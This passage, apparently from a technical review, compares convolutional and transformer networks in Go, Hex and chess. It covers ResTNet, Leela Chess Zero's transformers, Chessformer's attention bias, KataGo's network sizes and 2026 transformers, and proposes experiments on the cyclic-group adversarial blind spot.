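The team also trained both designs by self-play in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The convolutional network won 50.4% of its games against the former champion program MoHex, and ResTNet won 58.0%. Every game of Hex is decided by a connection, so this fits the idea that attention helps a network trace connections, but win rates also depend on other skills.

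### Rings and ladders after the same training

The first test on rings used 24 games between KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, taken from the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The team gave each 19×19 network an extra output that predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. They measured the average squared error of these predictions late in each game, when the ring's fate was settled. A fully confident wrong prediction has an error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, and an undecided prediction of 0 has an error of 1.

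The convolutional network's average error was 2.58 and ResTNet's was 1.07. ResTNet's results varied widely, but on average it was no better than a network that was undecided about every ring. The convolutional network did worse than an undecided answer in 20 of the 24 games and ResTNet in 11, according to the per-game errors in an appendix to the full version of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*.

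If the appendix numbers the games in the website's order, the convolutional network's four good results came from the only four games KataGo won. The network may have rated every ring as safe, which was right only when the ring survived. ResTNet's errors were also low in these four games, so it was not just rating every ring as doomed. Four games are too few to conclude much more.

In the second test, each network played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings, one taken from each game, with the ring already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its 720 games and ResTNet lost 23.91%. ResTNet did better from every opening, but its losses ranged from 0 to 15 of the 30 games, depending on the opening. Ju and colleagues don't report how much either network searched.

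The convolutional network also lost about 74% of its games from the openings that appear to match KataGo's four wins, so its low error on those games evidently did not mean that it understood the rings in them.

For the ladder test, the team collected more than 1.6 million ladders from Tygem games. The threatened stones escaped in half of the ladders. The team froze each network's weights and trained only a small new output, called a probe, to predict whether the stones would escape. If a simple probe can do this, the network has probably already computed much of the answer. The probe's predictions ranged from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and the team counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong.

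On 166,500 other ladders, the probe was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with ResTNet. Always giving the same confident answer would score 50%. ResTNet's higher score supports Tian and colleagues' suspicion that convolution has the wrong inductive bias for ladders. A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

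Ju and colleagues also examined the attention weights. In one ring position, a head gave nearly all its weight to white stones across the board that survived to the end of the game. In another, a head focused on three threatened black stones and the distant stone they could connect to. These are selected examples, and nobody tested whether changing the attention weights changed the network's output.

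### What ResTNet says about architecture

This comparison is the best like-for-like evidence that architecture matters for rings. Unlike KataGo and the pure transformer, the two networks were trained on the same games for the same number of steps, and they had the same number of blocks. Endangered rings are rare in human games too, so both networks had equally few to learn from. If this coverage gap were the whole explanation, the two should have done about equally badly.

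Convolution may have done worse partly because the network had too few layers, though the comparison does not show the cause. Ten residual blocks have about 20 convolutional layers, and stones on opposite sides of a 40-stone ring are 20 steps apart. A network that relays information one stone per layer would get it to the opposite side only in the last layer. ResTNet's three attention layers can pass information directly between distant stones.

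KataGo's 40-block network misjudged rings despite having about four times as many layers as a ten-block network. It might gain less from attention than the smaller network does, because it already has enough convolutional layers to pass information around a ring.

Another limitation is that the networks trained on human games, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the feedback loop of self-play. Ju and colleagues think self-play could reduce ResTNet's losses further. It could also increase them, since the pure transformer learnt to misjudge rings through self-play.

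The test starts with a ring that KataGo has already built, so it measures how well a network handles such a ring but not whether an opponent could get the network to build one. In full games, ResTNet might avoid these rings, or it might build others that it evaluates even less accurately.

The main limitation is that the adversary had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to ResTNet. An adaptive attack could sharply raise ResTNet's 23.91% loss rate, as it did the pure transformer's.

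### Why Leela Chess Zero left convolution

Distant squares matter more in chess than distant points in Go, because a rook, bishop or queen can cross the board in one move. The developers of Leela Chess Zero found that their convolutional networks missed ideas involving squares far apart, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. They blamed the small windows of convolution, which need at least seven steps to carry information from a1 to the opposite corner, h8.

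Too few layers can't be the whole reason, since Leela's large convolutional networks had far more than seven. As with the long curves in Pathfinder, a network can have enough range and still not learn to use it well.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023), the project first used attention only in the policy output, which made it possible to replace the rest of the network. The table shows how the transformers developed. Strength is the Elo difference from the last large convolutional network when each program plays the move its policy rates highest, without search.

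| Network | Date | Parameters | Operations per position | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolution) | December 2021 | 195 million | 12.5 billion | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | 5.6 billion | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | 4.0 billion | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 106 million | 4.2 billion | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191 million | 7.6 billion | +270 |

At first, switching to attention brought almost no gain in strength, though it more than halved the computation. The next version gained 110 points with fewer parameters. It had more layers and attention heads, but its main new idea was a better way to represent how the squares of a chessboard are related.

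### Teaching attention the geometry of chess

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe this method and measure its effect. Transformers for text and images often give nearby tokens more weight. In chess, distance is a poor guide, since a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be but lie on the same diagonal. Chessformer makes each of the 64 squares a token and computes how strongly square i attends to square j from

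score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d + bᵢⱼ

where qᵢ is the query of square i, kⱼ is the key of square j, and d is the length of these lists. The first part depends mainly on what is on the two squares, and the bias bᵢⱼ on where they are. In a simple version, the bias depends only on how many rows and columns apart the squares are, whatever the position. Chessformer computes new biases for every position, in three steps:

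1. It compresses the whole board into one short list of numbers.
2. From that list, it computes a set of mixing weights for each attention head.
3. It uses those weights to blend a stock of learnt templates, each with one number for every pair of squares.

Monroe and colleagues call this Geometric Attention Bias. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that Leela's code has the same module under the name "smolgen", which was added with BT2.

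In one example, a white rook stands on c1. The query-key part of the score highlights important pieces anywhere on the board, while the bias highlights squares a rook's move away. Together they direct the rook's attention to a pinned black knight on c5, which would expose a more valuable piece if it moved. One head's biases also change during a game, covering many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves late.

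To measure the effect, the team trained small transformers on the same collection of Leela's self-play games, varying the position encoding. They also trained an even smaller transformer with the new method.

| Position encoding | Parameters | Accuracy in predicting Leela's move | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learnt label for each square | 3.7 million | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Bias from rows and columns apart | 3.7 million | 57.5% | 63.2% | +40 |
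| Geometric Attention Bias | 4.0 million | 58.5% | 64.2% | +83 |
| Geometric Attention Bias, smaller network | 2.5 million | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 |

The Elo figures have a margin of error of 18 points. The smaller network was about as strong as the one with a label for each square, though it used about two thirds of the parameters and computation. All four networks are transformers trained on the same games, so this is direct evidence that an inductive bias better matched to the game can partly replace size.

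The earlier *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) supports the same conclusion. It tests a different encoding, which learns separate information for each pair of squares. This encoding improved move prediction by 1.83 percentage points over a label for each square, while doubling the size of the network improved it by about 1.5 points.

Monroe and colleagues compared a full-size Chessformer of 191 million parameters with a convolutional network of 195 million that Leela had used in tournaments. Without search, the Chessformer was 278 Elo points stronger. With search and equal thinking time, it led by 105 to 112 Elo points at three time limits, equivalent to a score of about 65%. Search evidently made up for part of the convolutional network's weakness, as it does for some mistakes in Go.

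Versions of Leela with a Chessformer also finished ahead of Stockfish in three online tournaments, though Stockfish's developers say their engine "continues to dominate" such events on the fastest hardware.

The full-size comparison is less controlled than the comparison between encodings, because the convolutional network came from an older training run. The Chessformer learnt from games that a strong transformer version of Leela played with 600 visits per move, so some of the Chessformer's lead may come from better training games.

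### Plain transformers that did poorly

The year after Leela's first transformer, however, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) found that a plain vision transformer did worse at chess than a convolutional network. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, they trained several architectures on more than a million games between strong human players. The transformer predicted the players' moves 47.4% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AlphaZero-style convolutional network, and finished last in their tournament.

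To compare the networks at equal speed, they had shrunk the transformer until it took about as long per position as the convolutional network. At that size it did only about a seventieth as many arithmetic operations as the convolutional network, because their graphics card ran convolution far more efficiently. BT4 does over 350 times as many operations per position as that small transformer. The poor result is therefore stronger evidence about a tiny, generic transformer on that hardware than about attention in general.

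Czech and colleagues also built a mixed network, which was about 30 Elo points stronger than the convolutional one. Attention may not be the reason, since the mixed network also used a more efficient type of convolution. When the team varied the number of transformer blocks while keeping speed roughly constant, accuracy was 58.67% with none, 58.67% with two and 57.57% with four.

They gained much more, up to 180 points, by changing the network's inputs and outputs. The new inputs included the difference in material and whether the players had bishops on opposite colours. The network had the capacity to work these out from the positions of the pieces, but supplying them directly saved it from having to learn them, much as KataGo's ladder and liberty inputs do in Go.

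Speed matters even more in Go, because an attention layer compares about 130,000 pairs of points on a full Go board, but only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares on a chessboard. *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) reports that a transformer designed for speed did better than residual networks on an ordinary processor, but only matched them on a graphics card.

The geometry of chess is also easier to build into a network. A rook always moves along rows and columns, so a network can learn in advance which squares to link. In Go, the stones between distant points determine whether those points belong together. Chessformer's gains therefore don't show that a similar bias would help a Go program judge rings.

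### Stronger play and resistance to attack

There is good evidence that an architecture better matched to a game plays it better. ResTNet beat the convolutional design on two sizes of Go board and in Hex, and the chess transformers became stronger as their position encoding improved. Plain attention does not guarantee better play, as the 9×9 results and Czech's experiments show.

These results don't establish whether such networks are also harder to exploit, because the ResTNet experiment used no adaptive attack and the chess papers included no trained attacker at all. Average strength is a poor substitute for testing against an adaptive attack, as KataGo's losses showed.

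Some chess positions suggest that transformers can correct particular blind spots. In one game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break through. Their largest transformer estimated a 76% chance of a draw and assigned 93% of its move probability to the only move that held the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as won for Leela's opponent, and it continued to do so for over 100 moves.

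Another example from the paper resembles the pairs of Go positions with a closed and a broken ring. Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn, but only if White has a pawn on b2. The transformer gave the advance a probability of 37% with that pawn on the board and under 5% without it. It had learnt which detail mattered in this position, though the example was chosen to illustrate the network's strengths.

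Transformers also have faulty shortcuts. Leela's developers found an attention head in BT4 that usually picks out the enemy pieces that can move to a given square. For the square f6, it wrongly included a knight on d4, from which a bishop could reach f6 but a knight can't.

The developers think the head separately checks whether a square is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away from f6 and whether it holds a type of piece that can reach f6 from somewhere. A black knight and a black bishop on other squares could both reach f6, so the knight on d4 passed both checks. Like the running total that Wu proposed for liberties, this rule is right in most positions but fails when one of two conditions that usually occur together holds without the other.

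Running the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues on both BT4 and its convolutional predecessor would take little compute. Fewer contradictions from BT4 would show that it is more reliable on ordinary positions. Testing whether it is also harder to exploit would require training new attackers against each network. The two networks from the ResTNet experiment are small enough that training attackers against them would take fairly little compute.

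## Larger networks and KataGo's move to transformers, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has properly tested whether a larger network would fix the mistake on rings. KataGo's networks have changed size several times since 2022, and in August 2026 the project began switching its self-play to transformers. But its developers were adding ring positions to the training games over the same years, so any improvement could have come from either the new networks or the added positions. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked also dates from May 2024, before the largest ones appeared.

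### KataGo's networks by size

KataGo's training log labels each network by its design, so b60c320 has 60 blocks and 320 channels. The ending "nbt" marks a nested bottleneck design, in which each block halves the number of channels, runs four 3×3 convolutions instead of the usual two, and then restores the full number of channels. A network with 18 of these blocks has about 72 such convolutions, almost as many as the 80 in an ordinary 40-block network, but far fewer weights.

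The table shows each network's size and the win rate of the strongest cyclic attack trained against it when KataGo plays at 4,096 visits. The layer and weight counts are estimates based on the labels.

| Network | Date | 3×3 layers | Weights | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b40c256 | June 2022 | 80 | 47 million | 97% |
| b60c320 | May 2023 | 120 | 111 million | 47% |
| b18c384nbt | December 2023 | 72 | 27 million | 65% |
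| b18c384nbt | May 2024 | 72 | 27 million | 75% |
| b28c512nbt | From May 2024 | 112 | 73 million | No known test |
| b40c768nbt | April 2026 | 160 | 236 million | No known test |

The 60-block network did best against the attacks, but probably not because of its size. The attacks differed in method and training time, and the networks had trained on different numbers of rings. According to the log, the first 18-block network was about as strong as the 60-block ones, though it had only a quarter as many weights.

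KataGo's training schedule allows a slightly better comparison. In January 2022, a 60-block network took over self-play while the 40-block network kept training on the same games. The training didn't include ring positions until December. The original attack kept working until well after that, so doubling the number of weights alone doesn't seem to have removed the mistake.

A doubling is a small increase, though. The b40c768nbt network has about five times as many weights as the network that lost 97% of its games in 2022, and it might evaluate rings much better just because it is larger.

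### What more layers can and can't fix

Size clearly matters for very small networks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a 6-block network with 64 channels that may match or beat many of the project's old 10-block networks in normal games at equal visits. However, according to the page, the network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races. Six ordinary blocks have about 12 layers of 3×3 convolution, fewer than the 18 needed to carry information from one corner of the board to the opposite corner. More layers should fix that problem, though the evidence for this weakness is the developers' experience, not a published test.

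Every network in the table has at least four times as many layers as information needs to cross the board. If Wu's theory of running totals is right, more depth could make the mistake worse. In the earlier illustration, going from 40 layers to 80 would raise the count for a ring with six liberties from about 20 to about 40.

Researchers could check this by training networks of different depths on games without endangered rings. If the deeper ones overrate rings more, that would support Wu's theory. If depth makes no difference, it becomes more likely that the networks learned a shortcut such as "closed rings are safe".

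### Rings added while the networks grew

The labels also show how much self-play data the project had collected when it made each network. The 60-block network of May 2023 had about 3.3 billion positions, and the strongest transformer in autumn 2026 had 6.5 billion. If games that began with a ring made up 0.08% to 0.3% of the added positions, as in the early years, they contributed roughly 3 to 10 million. A newer network may handle rings better simply because it trained on more of them.

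A network's general strength is a poor guide to how well it has learnt these cases. *Extra Networks* lists FD3, a network that competitive users trained privately in 2024 and released in April 2025. FD3 was probably as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger. But *Extra Networks* warns that it might lack some corrections for blind spots, because official training on blind spots continued through 2025. Another network, a small one, plays well against superhuman opponents but may choose poor moves when it is behind or in an unfamiliar situation.

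Very large boards are a clearer case of training fixing a weakness that larger networks had not. KataGo's official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 lines wide. A volunteer known as Friday9i started from these networks and trained a b28c512nbt network for months to play on large boards. It almost always beats the official networks on boards of that size. The design already had enough layers to cover the larger board, so the official networks probably lacked suitable training games.

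Blind spots involving rings may be harder to fix than those involving board size, because a new kind of ring can change which groups live, while a new board size leaves most local fights the same.

### The transformers of 2026

KataGo moved to transformers in stages. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, let developers train them experimentally, but the playing program could not yet run them. It also added support for Muon, a method of updating a network's weights that the project said trains much faster than its earlier methods. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first to officially support playing with transformers, which the project described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. On 25 August, the project added the first transformers to its public training run and said that self-play would soon switch to them.

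In July, KataGo still listed b40c768nbt, a convolutional network, as the strongest in the run. By autumn, a transformer labelled tf3-b11c768 had overtaken it. The label indicates 11 blocks and 768 channels, so the transformer is as wide as the convolutional network but has about a quarter as many blocks. The block counts aren't directly comparable, because one attention layer can link any two points on the board.

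KataGo's main ratings compare networks at equal visits, which favours slow networks because they get more computing time. The project estimates that doubling a network's speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points. A network that is 200 points stronger at equal visits but takes twice as long per position may therefore be no stronger in practice.

The transformers seem to pass this harder test too. The release notes describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a website that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest transformer in August without changing the number of visits. It reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". The company is describing its own product, though, and does not mention rings.

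On 15 September, the KataGo project reported that training was fast and healthy, but that problems with it were probably keeping the transformers weaker than they should be. The developers were testing fixes.

No one appears to have published a test of the 2026 transformers on cyclic groups. KataGo's ratings draw on more than two million games, but they can't replace such a test because the networks play only one another. The project includes a variety of networks to avoid circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but this doesn't help detect a weakness if all the networks share it.

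We can infer little about these new transformers from the one that Tseng's team attacked in 2024. The new ones are much stronger, and the KataGo project had been collecting ring positions for more than three years before it adopted them.

They also learnt from different games. The 2024 transformer learnt only from games played by transformers. KataGo's self-play did not switch to transformers until late August 2026, so its first transformers must have learnt mainly from games played by convolutional networks. They could have picked up those networks' mistakes along with the corrections. Comparing them with later transformers, which also learn from transformers' games, could show whether their judgement of rings changes.

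The most informative experiment now would be to attack one of these transformers. If an attack that needs little compute still beats it with rings, then attention, much greater strength and years of extra positions are not enough to remove the weakness, at least with KataGo's training method. If no attack works, the next step would be to attack the convolutional network b40c768nbt with the same effort. The two are similar in training data, since, judging by their labels, the transformer had only about 10% more self-play data behind it. If the convolutional network fails and the transformer doesn't, the architecture probably matters, although the convolutional network also trained on extra data from its makers.

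### Wu on what remains unsolved

Wu discusses rings in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview that does not mention transformers and may predate KataGo's move to them. He calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", although adding positions by hand mostly works. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. It still gets rare combinations wrong, such as a large enough ring in a race with an unusual mix of eyes, shared liberties and kos, sometimes with three or four groups involved at once.

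If the remaining failures involve larger rings, all three explanations could account for them. A network might have too few layers for large rings, apply a rule that works only for small ones, or have seen too few large ones in training. A useful test would therefore vary ring size separately from how often each size appears in training.

Wu also gives a new example of a rule that fails on loops. To judge whether an empty point is a real eye, players check the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the owner may eventually have to fill it to save some of the surrounding stones.

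A two-headed dragon is a group that forms a loop and lives even though both of its eyes look false. The two halves of the loop meet at both eyes, so each half has both eyes as liberties. The opponent cannot fill either eye, because a stone played there would have no liberties and each half would still have the other eye. Beginners often misjudge this shape too, but can usually learn it from one explanation.

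The eye rule makes a living loop look dead, whereas the cyclic attack relies on KataGo rating a doomed loop as safe, so the rule can't explain the attack by itself. It does show that a network could make either mistake, and that training it to treat every loop as unsafe would create a new problem.

Another of Wu's examples shows that training can help a lot with a single rare position. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, includes a string of more than a dozen stones with only one liberty. The opponent can't capture the string right away without losing a larger race. KataGo's ordinary networks misjudged the position badly. Wu trained a network for a week on games that all started from it, and about halfway through, the network began to find moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses.

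According to *Extra Networks*, that first network had only 20 blocks, so it made progress without being very large. But all its training was on one starting position, and rings vary too much for anyone to train on each kind separately.

When asked what to do differently, Wu wished for more experiments, since the project often had enough computing power for only one run. Wu would have liked to test, among other things, what size of network works best.

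### Evidence from top players

Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional who lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that chaotic play beats top programs even at large handicaps. His testimony fits the idea that programs are weakest in unfamiliar fights, but it doesn't show how often such play works or whether it involves rings.

In July 2026, the top South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026) describes quiet, territorial play in the deciding game and mentions no cyclic trick, so the result is not evidence about the blind spot.

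### A test of scale

A proper test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same games. Much of KataGo's data is public, and a short program can find closed rings on a board, so researchers could prepare one set of games without large rings and another with them. They could then train networks with 15, 60 and 240 million weights on each set, using one architecture, the same number of training positions and several runs per size. The largest would be about the size of the b40c768nbt network.

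As in the tests proposed earlier, the first measurement should be accuracy without search on unfamiliar rings, including living loops such as the two-headed dragon. If networks trained without rings are equally bad at every size, scale does not make up for the missing examples. If larger networks do better only when their training games include rings, and also do better on unfamiliar kinds of ring, size helps them learn more from each example.

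Each network would then need its own adaptive attack. All the attackers should start from the same weights and use the same amount of computation, including what it takes to run the network they attack. Researchers should test the networks both at equal visits and at equal computing time, since a larger network could otherwise look safer only because it got more computation.

The amount of training an attacker needs to win half its games would be a more useful measure than its final win rate. Because attackers can improve suddenly, each network should face several of them.

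Six attacks that each used as much compute as the big-ring attack or the attack on the 2024 transformer would take about 1,800 to 2,500 V100 days, roughly a tenth of the compute Tseng's team estimated for KataGo's 2022 network. The actual total would probably be higher, because both of those attacks started from an already well-trained adversary and larger defenders take more compute to run.

A much smaller first step would be to test the networks KataGo already distributes against the existing attackers and on a fixed set of ring positions. The b28c512nbt and b40c768nbt networks released in March and April 2026 are a good pair, because the same contributor helped train both and their designs differ mainly in size. Comparing them would not settle the question, because their training data were not identical, but it would show whether the full experiment is worth running.
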